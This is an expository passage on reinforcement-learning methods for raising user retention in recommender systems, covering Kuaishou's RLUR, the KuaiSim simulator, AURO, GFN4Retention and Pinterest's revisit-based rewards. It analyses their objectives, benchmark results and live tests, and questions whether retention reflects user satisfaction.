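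The released simulator may not use this formula. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, the earlier paper by Cai and colleagues, describes a simulator whose return module predicts a probability for each of days 1 to 10. *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks* (2024), which tests another retention method in KuaiSim, describes KuaiSim's return module similarly, as a daily return probability "expressed as a multinomial distribution". A multinomial model gives each day its own probability, and the ten probabilities add up to 1. It needs no clipping, and its return times don't have to be geometric. Next-day retention and mean return time could then change independently, whereas in the uncapped geometric model one determines the other for a single user.

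### What a policy can influence

In the pseudo-code, the simulator draws a return day only at the request that ends the session, and the only reward it uses is from that request. Suppose Mei makes ten requests. In one version of the visit, the first nine lists earn a reward of 2 each and the last earns 0, so the total is 18 and the response bias is 0. In another, the first nine earn 0 and the last earns 1, so the total is 1 and the response bias is 0.5. If the personal bias were equal, she would return sooner after the second version, even though its total reward is lower.

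A policy trained on return time therefore has no direct incentive to make the earlier lists good. It would also not be hard for the policy to predict when the last list is due. Its input history includes past leave signals, so it can count the requests since the session began, and average session length varies little in the benchmark.

The earlier lists can still matter through the personal bias. The network computes this bias from the user's state, which includes her viewing history, so despite its name it can change as each list adds to that history. If the network has learned from logs that people with many recent likes tend to return quickly, a policy can raise $b_u$ by collecting likes. Likes would then make her return sooner in the simulator, even though in the logs they may only be a sign of an active user.

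The history also includes earlier return times, so a user who came back quickly last time may get a higher return probability this time, as if from habit, even if the videos were no better. Zhao and colleagues don't report how strongly past returns affect the personal bias, so this feedback is possible under the equations but not confirmed.

KuaiSim can't represent a user opening the app many times a day, because Zhao and colleagues treat each calendar day in the logs as one session. Mei's return times of 12 hours 10 minutes and 36 hours 48 minutes both become one day. Twenty visits on Thursday would count as one session, while a single visit from 23:40 to 00:20 would count as two sessions and a next-day return. This matters when comparing KuaiSim with Kuaishou's live system, where most returns happen within several hours, according to Cai and colleagues. A policy that brings someone back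 at lunchtime as well as in the evening is rewarded for the extra visit in the live system but not in KuaiSim.

The logs may also miss entire days of a person's viewing because they cover only 7,551 videos. If Zhao and colleagues calculated return times from this filtered data, a day on which Mei watched only other videos would count as a day away.

KuaiSim limits the gap between visits to ten days, so no user ever leaves for good. The limit is based on how rarely longer gaps appear in the logs. But the logs contain return times only for people who came back, and the KuaiRand dataset excludes users who saw fewer than ten random videos. Someone who tried the app, disliked it and left would probably not be in the data. The rarity of long gaps is therefore weak evidence that recommendations rarely drive people away.

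Finally, the global bias stays constant once Zhao and colleagues have tuned it, while real return rates change from week to week. In data from a live short-video platform, Xue and colleagues found that the average probability of returning the next day was about 70% one week and 81% the next. The best policy in KuaiSim's retention benchmark improves on the weakest by about three percentage points. The simulator's constant conditions make this difference easy to detect. On a live platform, a developer would have to compare two groups of users over the same period, because with a before-and-after comparison they could easily mistake a weekly rise in return rates for an effect of the policy.

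### Two versions of the retention benchmark

The retention benchmark compares three methods. CEM, the cross-entropy method, tries many settings at random, keeps the best and searches near them. TD3 is a general reinforcement-learning method, trained here on return time. RLUR is Kuaishou's own method for shortening return times. Zhao and colleagues published different results in the first preprint and the NeurIPS conference version. *Online simulator for RL-based recommendation*, the guide that accompanies the KuaiSim code, gives the conference results.

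| Method | Return time in days, preprint | Retention, preprint | Return time in days, NeurIPS | Retention, NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 2.036 | 0.587 | 3.573 | 0.572 |
| TD3 | 2.009 | 0.592 | 3.556 | 0.581 |
| RLUR | 1.892 | 0.618 | 3.481 | 0.607 |

The order is the same in both versions, but return times are more than a day and a half longer in the later one. RLUR's return time is 7% shorter than CEM's in the preprint and less than 3% shorter in the later version. Its lead in retention grows slightly, from 3.1 to 3.5 percentage points.

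The supplement doesn't explain the change. All six figures in the preprint are identical to those Cai and colleagues had published seven months earlier from their own KuaiRand simulator. Zhao and colleagues describe their figures as averages over five sets of results, while Cai and colleagues averaged the last 50 training episodes. Two separate experiments are unlikely to agree to the third decimal place on all six figures. The preprint may have reused the earlier results, in which case the later figures could be the first from KuaiSim itself.

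The later figures look inconsistent at first, since a return probability of 0.572 for every user would give a mean return time of about 1.75 days, not 3.573. But the mean can be much longer if users differ in how active they are. Suppose half the users have $p = 0.95$ and half have $p = 0.2$. Before any cap, the two averages are

$$\frac{0.95 + 0.2}{2} = 0.575 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{0.95} + \frac{1}{0.2}\right) \approx 3.03 \text{ days}.$$

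The ten-day limit makes it harder to reach 3.573 days. If the simulator records every longer gap as ten days, the mean wait for a user with probability $p$ is

$$\frac{1 - (1-p)^{10}}{p}.$$

The mean in the example then drops to 2.76 days. A more extreme mixture can still reproduce CEM's later results, for example if about 52% of users are certain to return the next day and the rest have only about a 0.1 probability of doing so. If the simulator instead redraws any gap longer than ten days, no mixture of users with geometric return times can reproduce those results, because at a retention of 0.572 the mean return time couldn't exceed about 3.14 days. The later figures therefore require either a sharply divided population and a cap that doesn't redraw long gaps, or a return model that isn't geometric.

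Settings outside the return formula can also affect the results. In the preprint, Zhao and colleagues trained TD3 with different limits on the number of requests per session. Its return time was shortest with a limit of 20 and between 2.2 and 2.3 days with the other limits. If the shortest time matches TD3's benchmark result of 2.009 days, changing the limit moved the return time by at least 0.19 days, more than the 0.144-day difference between CEM and RLUR. Session length isn't in the formula for $p$, so it must affect returns indirectly, perhaps through the viewing history or what the policy learns in sessions of that length.

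A mixed population also affects which users a policy should focus on. In the two-group example, before any cap, raising the slow group's return probability from 0.2 to 0.25 increases overall retention by 2.5 percentage points and shortens the mean return time by half a day. Raising the fast group's probability from 0.95 to 1 increases retention by the same amount and, over time, adds just as many daily active users, but it shortens the mean return time by only 0.026 days. Training a policy to minimize average return time therefore rewards the first change about nineteen times as much, even though a company that counts daily active users would value the two equally.

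## How does Kuaishou train a recommender to shorten the time until the next visit?

Kuaishou's method sets the weights in the formula that ranks videos, choosing them to minimize a user's total time away over all her future visits. Cai and colleagues published it in 2023 as RLUR (Reinforcement Learning for User Retention). The basic idea fits in one line of mathematics, and most of the rest corrects for the fact that return times are observed late and depend heavily on who the user is and what else is going on in her life. In a live test, RLUR raised daily active users by 0.2% over Kuaishou's comparison method. Cai and colleagues report no measure of whether users were more satisfied.

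### Eight weights and six videos

When Mei's app requests more videos, other models have already predicted how she would respond to each candidate. Each model predicts one kind of feedback, such as watch time, a like or a follow, so every video $j$ has eight scores, $x_{j1}$ to $x_{j8}$. RLUR's policy takes in Mei's state and outputs eight weights, $a_1$ to $a_8$. The ranking score of each video is the weighted sum

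$$f_j = a_1 x_{j1} + a_2 x_{j2} + \dots + a_8 x_{j8},$$

and Mei receives the six videos with the highest scores.

Suppose one model predicts the chance she finishes a video and another the chance she comments on it. A video about dripping taps scores 0.9 and 0.01, and one about the singers' quarrel scores 0.6 and 0.1. If both weights are 1, the tap video has the higher total, 0.91 to 0.70. If the policy raises the weight on comments to 5, the quarrel video does, 1.10 to 0.95.

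Learning to choose eight numbers is far easier than learning to choose six videos from a huge catalogue, though it limits what the policy can do. RLUR can favour videos that will probably get comments over videos that people will probably finish, but it can't promote a video for a quality that none of the eight scores reflects. If no model predicts whether Mei will be glad she watched a video, the policy can find the ones she'll be glad she watched only to the extent that their predicted feedback differs from that of other videos.

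### Adding up the gaps

Let $T_i$ be the return time after session $i$. RLUR looks for the policy that minimizes the expected value of

$$T_1 + \gamma T_2 + \gamma^2 T_3 + \dots, \qquad \gamma = 0.95.$$

Mei's two known gaps contribute $12.2 + 0.95 \times 36.8$, or about 47 hours. The critic estimates the discounted waiting time still to come, so lower values are better.

The sum has one term per session, but the policy acts at every request. A request in the middle of a visit has no return time of its own, so its cost is zero, and the critic moves its estimate towards the estimate for the next request, with a discount factor of 1. At the last request of a session, it moves its estimate towards

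$$T_i + 0.95 \times (\text{estimate at the first request of the next session}).$$

Suppose Mei usually returns after 12 hours. If every gap is 12 hours, the discounted total is $12/(1-0.95) = 240$ hours, so a well-trained critic would estimate about 240 throughout her visit. If she then stays away for 36.8 hours, the target for her last request becomes $36.8 + 0.95 \times 240 = 264.8$, and the critic raises its estimate for the weights that produced the last list. Further rounds of training carry the full increase back to the earlier requests.

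With a discount factor below 1 at every request, the weight of a return time would shrink with each request that comes before it. If the factor were 0.95 and each visit had ten requests, the return time after the current visit would count at 63% of its full weight when the visit's first list is chosen. A return time a hundred requests ahead, or ten visits, would count at less than 1%. With a factor of 1 within visits and 0.95 between them, a return time ten visits ahead keeps 60% of its weight, however many requests those visits contain.

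Discounting within a session would also create a bad incentive, because return time is a penalty and discounting shrinks penalties that come later. If Mei stays away for 24 hours after her visit, a discount factor of 0.95 per request makes that gap count as 15.1 hours at the start of a ten-request visit and 9.1 hours at the start of a twenty-request visit. The policy could therefore reduce its penalty by prolonging the session, even if she came back no sooner.

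The discount factor between sessions applies once per visit, however much time has passed, unlike the time-based discount in SlateQ's trial on YouTube. A future gap between visits loses half its weight after 13 or 14 sessions. That is four or five days for someone who opens the app three times a day, and nearly four weeks for someone who opens it every other day.

Zou, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems*, had earlier proposed a reward of $\beta/v$ for a return after time $v$, where $\beta$ is a constant. Under this formula, shortening a gap from two hours to one adds $\beta/2$ to the reward, more than a thousand times as much as shortening one from 48 hours to 47. RLUR's basic objective sums the return times, so the two improvements count equally. A policy trained on the reciprocal therefore gains most from people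 who already return within hours, whereas one trained on the sum can gain more from long absences, because they have more hours to save.

### A second critic for a late signal

For *ResAct*, an earlier retention method, Xue, Cai and colleagues (2022) tracked 99,899 randomly selected users of a short-video platform for months. A quarter of these users had an average return time below 4.3 hours, and three quarters had one below 11.3 hours, so a policy must typically wait several hours for a return time. There were about four requests per session, so roughly three in four had no return time attached.

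A policy that learned from return times alone would have little to go on at first. RLUR therefore trains a second critic on rewards that arrive at every request. They consist of watch time, interactions such as likes and comments, and a bonus for novelty. The policy then looks for weights that make the first critic's estimate low and the second's high. In outline, it minimizes

$$\lambda_T\, Q_T(s,a) - \lambda_I\, Q_I(s,a),$$

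where $Q_T$ is the estimated waiting time, $Q_I$ is the estimated total of the immediate rewards, and the two $\lambda$s set their relative importance. With separate critics, a large and frequent reward for watch time doesn't distort the estimate of return time.

The novelty bonus measures how unfamiliar a user state is, not whether a video is new to the user. It is computed with random network distillation, which uses two neural networks. The first has random, fixed parameters and turns each user state into a list of numbers, and the second is trained to predict those numbers. The prediction error is small for states similar to those that appeared often in training and large for unfamiliar ones. Adding this error to the reward encourages the policy to try weights that lead to unfamiliar states.

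Because of the second critic, RLUR doesn't optimize return time alone. Suppose two sets of weights would both bring Mei back after 12 hours, but one would keep her watching for 55 minutes and the other for 20. RLUR's training favours the first because watch time is also a reward. Rewarding engagement can speed up learning if engagement tends to go with early return, but the resulting policy can also delay her return slightly if that adds enough watch time. The two $\lambda$s determine how much is enough.

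### Dividing by a predicted gap

Much of the variation in return times has nothing to do with the recommendations. Mei may return late because she is on a flight, and another user may return early because of a big news event. Cai and colleagues call this problem uncertainty, and they reduce it by comparing each return time with a prediction.

First they choose a threshold $T_\beta$, a percentile of the return times in the data. A classifier then predicts the probability $q$ that a user will return before the threshold. Since she stays away at least as long as $T_\beta$ with probability $1-q$, her mean return time can't be lower than

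$$(1-q)\,T_\beta.$$

This is Markov's inequality. With a threshold of 24 hours and $q = 0.7$, Mei has a 30% chance of staying away for at least a day. Even if she came back instantly every other time, her average would be $0.3 \times 24 = 7.2$ hours. RLUR divides the actual return time by this lower bound and limits the result to 3:

$$\text{score} = \min\left(\frac{T}{(1-q)\,T_\beta},\; 3\right).$$

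Suppose two users both return after 12 hours. If the first had a 0.7 chance of an early return, the bound is 7.2 hours and her score is $12/7.2 = 1.67$. If the second had a 0.2 chance, the bound is 19.2 hours and her score is $12/19.2 = 0.625$. Lower scores are better, so the policy gets more credit for the second user, who was less likely to return early.

The division rewards the policy when people return earlier than predicted, and the prediction can itself depend on earlier recommendations. If dull videos leave Mei with $q = 0.5$ and she returns after 20 hours, her score is $20/12 = 1.67$. With better videos, $q$ rises to 0.7 and she returns after 12 hours, but her score is still $12/7.2 = 1.67$. The policy has brought her back eight hours sooner and gets no credit, because the classifier predicted the improvement. How often this happens depends on how strongly the classifier's inputs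 reflect what the user has been watching. A classifier that used only the user's age and the day of the week would remove noise without removing this credit, though it would also predict less accurately.

The lower bound can also be far below the true mean. The table assumes a constant hazard, the continuous version of the geometric model, and again uses a 24-hour threshold.

| Chance of return within 24 hours | Mean return time | Lower bound | Average score, limited to 3 |
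|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 19.9 h | 7.2 h | 1.83 |
| 0.2 | 107.6 h | 19.2 h | 2.32 |

The second user's mean wait is more than five times the first's, but her average score is only about a quarter higher. In KuaiSim's benchmark, minimizing average return time strongly favoured shortening slow returners' waits, and the normalization here removes that preference. If the policy shortened both users' waits by 10% and the predictions stayed the same, the slow user's wait would fall by more than five times as many hours as the fast user's. But her average score would fall by 0.062, compared with 0.088 for the fast user. Her improvement would count about 30% less, mainly because so many of her gaps would still be long enough to score 3.

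The limit keeps a few extreme absences from dominating the training, but it also gives long absences of different lengths the same score. In the example, the first user's score reaches the limit of 3 after 21.6 hours, and the second user's after 57.6 hours. The first user's score is the same whether she returns tomorrow night or next month, so the policy gains nothing for that one gap if she returns at the earlier time.

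The objective doesn't accommodate permanent departure, because it sums over an endless series of sessions and so assumes that each visit leads to another. Xue and colleagues had the same difficulty with the *ResAct* data and left out the average return time because it could be infinite for users who appeared only once. A training system could drop such users, but then it would learn nothing from losing them. It could also record the maximum score of 3 for the final gap and end the sum there, but that would be worse. A loyal user with a score of 1 after every visit adds $1/(1-0.95) = 20$ to the sum in the long run, while a user who leaves at once would add only 3, so the policy could lower the sum by driving people away. Recording another 3 for every visit that the departed user might have made would bring her total to 60 and remove this incentive.

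### Separate policies, close to the old one

Some users come back quickly whatever they see, and they also contribute more sessions to the logs. In the *ResAct* data, a user at the 75th percentile had 85 sessions and one at the 25th had 30. A policy trained on all sessions together would learn mostly from these active users, and it could treat whatever they tend to receive as a reason people return. Cai and colleagues call this bias. RLUR has separate policies for high-activity and low-activity users, each with its own parameters.

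Having two policies also lets each group have weights that suit it. A single policy might adopt weights that suit active users slightly better and inactive users much worse, because active users contribute more sessions. The same problem can still occur within each group on a smaller scale, and the division doesn't distinguish users who are active out of habit from those who are active because the videos are good.

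Finally, RLUR adds a penalty for drifting from the logged policy. A return time is known only hours or days later, when the policy has already changed, so the new policy must learn from the results of weights set by an older one. If the new policy moves far from those weights, the critic has to extrapolate, and its estimates can be badly wrong. For example, if the logged weight on comments were always between 0.5 and 1.5, the critic might estimate that a weight of 10 would bring everyone back within an hour, and the logs would contain no data to correct it. A strong penalty makes training more stable but also limits how much the policy can improve on the old one.

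ResAct addresses the same problem through the structure of its policy. It first trains a network to imitate the policy that produced the logs, and uses it to generate several actions that policy might have taken. A second network adds a small correction, the residual, to each action, and a critic picks the best of the corrected actions. With return time as the reward, Xue and colleagues report a score of 0.798, against 0.640 for plain imitation and 0.684 for the best competing method. These scores are estimates from logged sessions, reweighted to resemble what the new policy would have done, so they don't show how people would have responded to ResAct itself.

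### The offline comparison

Cai and colleagues first compared RLUR with the cross-entropy method (CEM) and TD3 in a simulator built from the KuaiRand logs. CEM is a random search that might draw a hundred sets of eight weights, keep the ten with the shortest return times and centre the next draw on those. It needs no critic, but in this simple form it finds one set of weights for all users, whereas a reinforcement-learning policy can change the weights with each request.

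TD3 uses critics and extends DDPG, an older method whose policy outputs numbers such as ranking weights directly and shifts them in whichever direction the critic rates higher. The policy can therefore end up favouring actions that the critic overrates. *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks* describes three ways TD3 counters this. It trains two critics and uses the worse of their two estimates, which for return times is the longer predicted wait. It updates the policy less often than the critics, so that their estimates can settle first. It also adds a little noise to the actions when it computes the critics' targets, so that a single overrated action has less influence.

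Cai and colleagues also tested two reduced versions of RLUR, which differ in their discount factor:

| Version | Mean return time (days) | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0 | 2.001 | |
| Discount factor 0.9 | 1.961 | 58 minutes shorter |
| Full RLUR | 1.892 | 99 minutes shorter |

With a discount factor of 0 between sessions, a policy is trained to shorten only the time until the next return. This version improves on TD3's mean of 2.009 days by only about 12 minutes. Raising the factor to 0.9 trains the policy to shorten later gaps too, and reduces the mean gap by nearly an hour. This implies that a recommendation in the simulator affects more than one future return, presumably through the user's history.

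The remaining techniques together bring the larger gain. But the comparison adds them all at once, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the second critic, the division by a predicted gap, the separate policies or the penalty. If most of the 99 minutes came from the second critic, the simulator would be rewarding engagement, which also makes simulated users return in models like KuaiSim. If most came from dividing by the predicted gap, the gain would have more to do with removing noise.

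### A hundred days on the live app

On the live app, Cai and colleagues compared RLUR with CEM day by day. The gap between the two in daily active users and retention grew slowly for 80 days and then sharply until about day 100, when it settled at the following values:

| Measure | RLUR's gain over CEM | Smallest gain the authors call significant |
|---|---|---|
| App openings | 0.450% | not given |
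| Daily active users | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Day-1 retention | 0.053% | 0.01% |
| Day-7 retention | 0.063% | 0.01% |

These gains are small in percentage terms, but Kuaishou averaged 410.2 million daily users in 2025, so 0.2% would be about 820,000 more people a day if the gain held across the whole user base. The 0.053% gain in next-day retention means that 53 more people in every 100,000 return the next day if it is in percentage points, or about 40 more if it is relative to a retention rate of 75%. Either way, almost everyone in the test would have made the same choice about returning the next day under CEM.

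The thresholds in the last column are general ones for short-video platforms. Confidence intervals would better show whether the four gains could be due to chance, because they account for how many people were in the test and how much their behaviour varied. Still, the retention gains are five or six times the threshold, and all four measures moved in the same direction. The sharp rise after day 80 is harder to explain, because a policy that learns steadily should bring gains that grow steadily. Repeating the test would help show whether the rise came from RLUR or from some event that affected the two groups differently. Cai and colleagues also write both that the gaps converged and that daily active users and retention continue to increase, so the eventual size of the effect is a little uncertain.

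App openings rose by more than twice as much as daily active users, which suggests that many of the extra openings came from people who would have used the app that day anyway. If a million daily users each open the app five times, a 0.45% rise in openings is 22,500 extra openings. A 0.2% rise in daily users is 2,000 people, who account for 10,000 openings if they use the app like everyone else. The other 12,500, more than half, must come from people opening the app more often within the day. RLUR's objective rewards these extra visits. Most people in the *ResAct* data returned within half a day on average, and for someone who already comes every morning and evening, the only way to shorten the gap is to add a visit in between.

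RLUR did better than CEM in the live test, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding early return, because RLUR also rewards watch time and interactions and can adjust its weights to each user's state. A third group using RLUR without the return-time critic would have shown how much that critic contributes.

Cai and colleagues reported in 2023 that Kuaishou had long since launched RLUR across its app. *OneRec Technical Report* (Zhou, Deng and colleagues, 2025), also from Kuaishou, proposes replacing the recommender's usual chain of separate stages with a single generative model. A recommender built entirely that way might have no separate feedback scores for RLUR to weight, but it could still use return time as a reward.

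### Does retention reflect satisfaction?

RLUR's formulas contain the hours a user is away, watch time, interactions and the novelty of a state, but no term for satisfaction. The tests report return time, app openings, retention and daily active users. Cai and colleagues state that retention reflects satisfaction, but the earlier papers they cite support this less than the citation suggests.

Zou and colleagues come closest to an argument. They reason that satisfied users will use the system more often, so the time between visits can reflect satisfaction. The premise is plausible, but it doesn't follow that people who come back sooner are more satisfied. Mei's visit at the bus stop came only 12 hours after her previous one and had nothing to do with how good the videos were. A shorter gap would be good evidence of satisfaction only if satisfaction were the main thing that shortens gaps, and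 Zou and colleagues build their reward formula on that assumption without first testing it. They also describe satisfaction as having two parts, instant engagement such as clicks and purchases, and long-term engagement, meaning the desire to stay longer and come back repeatedly. On that definition, frequent returns count as satisfaction whatever the user thinks of them, so no survey could disprove the claim that users who return sooner are more satisfied.

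*Returning is Believing* (2017) instead models when users click and when they return in order to collect as many clicks as possible from a population over a fixed period. The paper proves that a recommender that ignores returns keeps losing clicks at a steady rate compared with the best possible policy, while the total loss under the paper's method grows ever more slowly. Experiments with simulations and logs from Yahoo's front-page news support the method. These results give a company that wants clicks a good reason to care about returns. A return is valuable here because it gives the user another chance to click, even if they came back out of boredom.

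*ResAct*, which shares several authors with the RLUR paper, optimizes return time and session length. When Xue and colleagues combined the two, they weighted return time at 0.7 and session length at 0.3 to suit the platform's operational metrics. The paper links return to something like a user's judgement in a second dataset, which they made from film ratings because no public data on long-term engagement existed. But they assumed that long-term engagement is proportional to the rating, so the dataset can't serve as evidence that people come back more often to what they rate highly. In their ethics statement, they instead warn that because ResAct increases how long and how often people use the product, "it will inevitably cause addiction issues". They suggest weaker personalization for some users, for example according to age, as a partial remedy.

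*Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (Xu, Chung and colleagues, 2022), a Google paper that RLUR also cites, is more cautious. It studies revisiting as one specific aspect of long-term experience and says that researchers are still working out what a good long-term experience is. It also points out that a later visit is only weakly connected to any single recommendation. On this view, a rise in retention is worth having but doesn't show how other aspects of the experience have changed.

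Cai and colleagues' live test could have provided better evidence than any of these citations. It ran RLUR on one group of people and CEM on a comparable group for more than a hundred days. A short survey asking both groups whether their time on the app had been worth it would have shown whether the group that opened the app more often was also more satisfied.

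## What have later retention methods changed?

The methods that followed RLUR mostly changed which recommendations get credit when a user returns. Two from Kuaishou and its collaborators still train directly on return times. Pinterest's methods reward things people do during a visit or within a week of it, and a method tested on Facebook concentrates on a visit's most memorable moments. These methods raised retention slightly in live tests, but none of the papers reports asking users whether a visit had been worth it.

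### AURO and changing behaviour

Users' behaviour may change after a policy is trained on their logs. On the live platform that Xue and colleagues studied for AURO, comments were three times as frequent at 8 a.m. as at 3 a.m., and they found no clear pattern that a developer could write as a rule. AURO therefore tries to detect changes from the critic's estimates.

During training, AURO takes 256 user states at a time, ranks them by the critic's estimate of total reward, and divides them into four groups. An extra network, the state abstraction, learns to give similar outputs for states in the same group and different outputs for states in different groups. The policy receives this output along with its usual information about the user. If people start returning later than they used to in similar circumstances, the critic's estimates fall, the output changes, and the policy can switch to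 other ranking weights. To find better weights, AURO compares six candidates, each a step further in the direction that raises the estimate from an optimistic version of the critic, and uses the one with the best average estimate.

The reward is simpler than RLUR's. The last request of a session gets a reward of −0.1 times the return time, and every other request gets zero. Watch time and likes don't affect it. Each session is a separate episode, so the policy is trained only on the next return.

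AURO also applies a discount factor of 0.9 at every request, so, unlike RLUR, it creates an incentive to prolong sessions. A two-day absence counts as 0.77 days at the first request of a ten-request session, but only 0.27 days at the first request of a twenty-request session.

Xue and colleagues tested AURO in a version of KuaiSim that changes the probabilities of leaving and returning from episode to episode. The mean return time was 1.531 days for AURO and 1.706 for RLUR. Removing either of AURO's two new components made it do worse than RLUR, with a mean of 1.868 days without the exploration step and 1.803 without the state abstraction. The results come from step 20,000 of a 50,000-step training run, which favours methods that learn quickly, and Xue and colleagues note that RLUR takes longer to converge.

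The live test ran for two weeks on a short-video platform averaging 25 million active users a day. AURO raised the average return rate over seven days by 0.138 per thousand compared with RLUR, with a reported uncertainty of 0.089. If that figure is a difference in the share of users, it amounts to about 3,450 people in 25 million. Comments rose by 8.4 per thousand, about sixty times the gain in return rate, and the rate at which users marked videos as disliked fell by 1.9%. The drop in dislikes is some evidence that the recommendations improved, since a dislike is an explicit judgement. But a visit like Mei's on Wednesday wouldn't show up in that rate, because she liked the videos but regretted how she spent the evening.

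### GFN4Retention and the path through a session

*Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks* treats a session as a path from the first request to the last. Its method, GFN4Retention, is designed to make the probability of each path proportional to its reward. Suppose one list leads to a session with a reward of 0.8 and another to one with a reward of 0.4. An ordinary reinforcement-learning policy would end up showing only the first. GFN4Retention would show the first list two-thirds of the time and the second one-third, so it keeps exploring but often shows the worse list.

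The reward for a whole session combines return and engagement:

$$R = \mathcal{R}\; e^{\alpha (r_1 + r_2 + \dots)}.$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the retention reward, the $r$s are the immediate rewards for each list, and $\alpha$ sets how much the immediate rewards count. In the live test, $\mathcal{R}$ was the reciprocal of the return time, and the immediate reward was rescaled watch time. Because $e^{0.69}$ is about 2, at $\alpha = 1$ an extra 0.69 units of immediate reward make up for a return time twice as long. In the simulator, return times were shortest with $\alpha$ near 1 and longer when $\alpha$ was much lower or higher.

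To divide the credit for a return among the lists, the method estimates a flow $F(s)$ for every state. At the end of the session, the flow should equal $\mathcal{R}$. Earlier flows should satisfy

$$F(s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t) = e^{\alpha r_t}\,F(s_{t+1})\,P_B(s_t \mid s_{t+1}),$$

where $P$ is the probability of moving to the next state under the policy and $P_B$ is the estimated probability that the next state came from this one. Training adjusts the estimates until the two sides nearly agree. A list therefore becomes more probable if it earns more immediate reward or leads to states from which people tend to return quickly.

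This calculation assumes that the list determines the next state. But Mei might like a list one evening and skip it another, so the method can credit the list for a response that depended on her mood.

In KuaiSim, GFN4Retention's mean return time was 1.496 days, against 1.786 for RLUR. Removing the immediate rewards cut the click rate by 45% but raised return time by only 4.7%, to about 1.57 days. This small increase is surprising in a simulator where better responses are meant to bring people back. KuaiSim's return formula uses only the reward from the last list, which may explain the result, since a policy trained only on return can neglect clicks on earlier lists. The paper doesn't break down clicks by their position in the session, which would be the obvious way to check.

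The table shows mean return times in days for methods that several papers tested on KuaiRand-based simulators. The 1.496-day figure and AURO's 1.531 days come from different settings, so they are not directly comparable.

| Method | RLUR paper | KuaiSim, NeurIPS version | GFN4Retention paper | AURO paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 2.036 | 3.573 | 1.889 | 1.858 |
| TD3 | 2.009 | 3.556 | 2.382 | 1.772 |
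| RLUR | 1.892 | 3.481 | 1.786 | 1.706 |
| The paper's new method | 1.892 (RLUR) | none | 1.496 | 1.531 |

TD3's return time varies by almost 1.8 days across the four papers. It beats CEM in three of them and loses by half a day in the fourth. RLUR beats both in all four, and that consistent ranking is more useful than any single return time. Neither new paper tests the other's method, so the results don't show which new method is better.

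### Decision transformers

A decision transformer learns to choose actions from logged sequences, without a critic. It uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, which can learn to predict the next element of a sequence. Each logged action comes with a label for the reward that followed. After training, a developer enters the label for a high reward, such as a user's quick return, and the model produces an action that tended to accompany that label.

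DT4Rec (Zhao, Zou and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to retention. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues, 2025) describes it as automatically grouping rewards into labels while preserving their order from lowest to highest. Without that order, the model would have to learn separately what each label means.

This approach assigns credit only implicitly, because the model learns which recommendations went together with early returns without estimating what each one contributed. Suppose the users who return fastest in the logs are commuters who watch comedy clips. Given a quick return as its target, the model may show Mei comedy too, even though the commuters return quickly because they take the train twice a day. Adding travel habits to the user state would help, but app logs contain few such facts.

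### Credit for a saved item

A reward based on return time doesn't show what a person came back for. Pinterest has better information about this because its users save images, called Pins, to their profiles and can reopen them later. If Mei saves a ramen recipe and opens it from her profile three days later, Jiang and colleagues credit the recipe with the revisit, not the other Pins she saw.

Pinterest's ranking model already predicted clicks and saves. Jiang and colleagues added a prediction of whether the user will save a Pin and then revisit it, and gave it 1.27 times the weight of a save in the ranking score. The method needs no reinforcement learning because each saved Pin gets a yes-or-no label within a week.

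The label also covers weaker events than Mei's return to the recipe. A save counts as revisited if she taps the Pin in her profile within the following six days, or if she scrolls past it there on the same day. Same-day views amount to 25.8% of saves, and taps within the week to 9%. If these figures count each save at most once, at least 65% of the positive labels come from same-day views without a tap. The model therefore learns largely from Pins that people saw again on the day they saved them, perhaps without leaving the app.

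Jiang and colleagues tested the method for two months on two groups of about 12 million users. Active users rose by 0.10%. Taps on saved Pins within the week rose by 1.18%, but saves also rose by 0.94%, so taps per save rose by only about 0.24%. Most of the extra taps therefore came from people saving more Pins.

The method also changed which topics people saved. Beauty, architecture and entertainment, which had high predicted rates of saving and revisiting, gained the most saves, while finance, health and quotes lost some. This could be a loss for users, because a saved item can be useful without a revisit for the model to record. For example, someone might save an exercise for back pain and then do it from memory.

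Jiang and colleagues write that revisiting a saved item "arguably indicates user satisfaction". It is better evidence than a return visit alone, because someone who opens a saved recipe probably wants the recipe, and Mei's aimless visit at the bus stop would not count. They also found that people who revisited sooner were active on more days in the following month, but they point out that more active people may simply come back sooner.

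### Rewards for behaviour that predicts a return

In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) looked for other behaviour at Pinterest that could stand in for a return. They tried to predict which people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks would be active on at least three days in each of the next two. About 4% were. Given a single day's behaviour for one person from this 4% and one from the rest, a model would correctly identify the person from the 4% in 65% to 70% of cases.

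Wang and colleagues found that people who clicked more than usual for them were more likely to become active. But when they divided clicks by the number of Pins seen, the relationship reversed. The same happened with brief looks at many different topics. Saves and long explorations from one Pin to related ones predicted later activity under both measures. A developer who rewarded clicks because they predict return could therefore reward restless browsing.

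Wang and colleagues also found that people returned sooner after longer sessions. When sessions were split at five minutes, the median difference in return time was about 2.2 hours. They acknowledge that this is observational. Regular users may well have both longer sessions and shorter gaps between them, in which case a policy that lengthens sessions might not bring anyone back sooner.

From these results, they built three rewards:

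- A Pin gets credit for saves, downloads and screenshots later in the same session, discounted by the number of steps in between. With a discount factor of 0.9, a save at the second step and a download at the fourth, each worth 1, earn it $0.9 + 0.9^3 = 1.63$.
- A Pin gets a penalty if the user opens it, closes it almost at once and takes no further useful action.
- A Pin that the user engages with counts double in training if it is unlike her established interests.

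The penalty shows how using a proxy for return can lower retention for some users. Wang and colleagues first applied it to everyone who closed a Pin within one second. Overall results on the home feed improved, but longer measurement showed that retention and engagement were falling among less regular users, which the early averages had not revealed. A half-second threshold worked better for these users, and with that change the trends were positive for both them and regular users.

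The live results below use different measures of retention on different platforms, so their sizes aren't directly comparable, but each row lists the retention gain alongside the change in time spent. In the last row, the change in time spent comes from a test that rewarded later downloads and screenshots. Wang and colleagues don't say whether the rise in weekly active users came from that test or from one that rewarded later saves.

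| Method | Compared with | Change in retention | Change in time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AURO | RLUR | 7-day return rate +0.014% | +0.026% |
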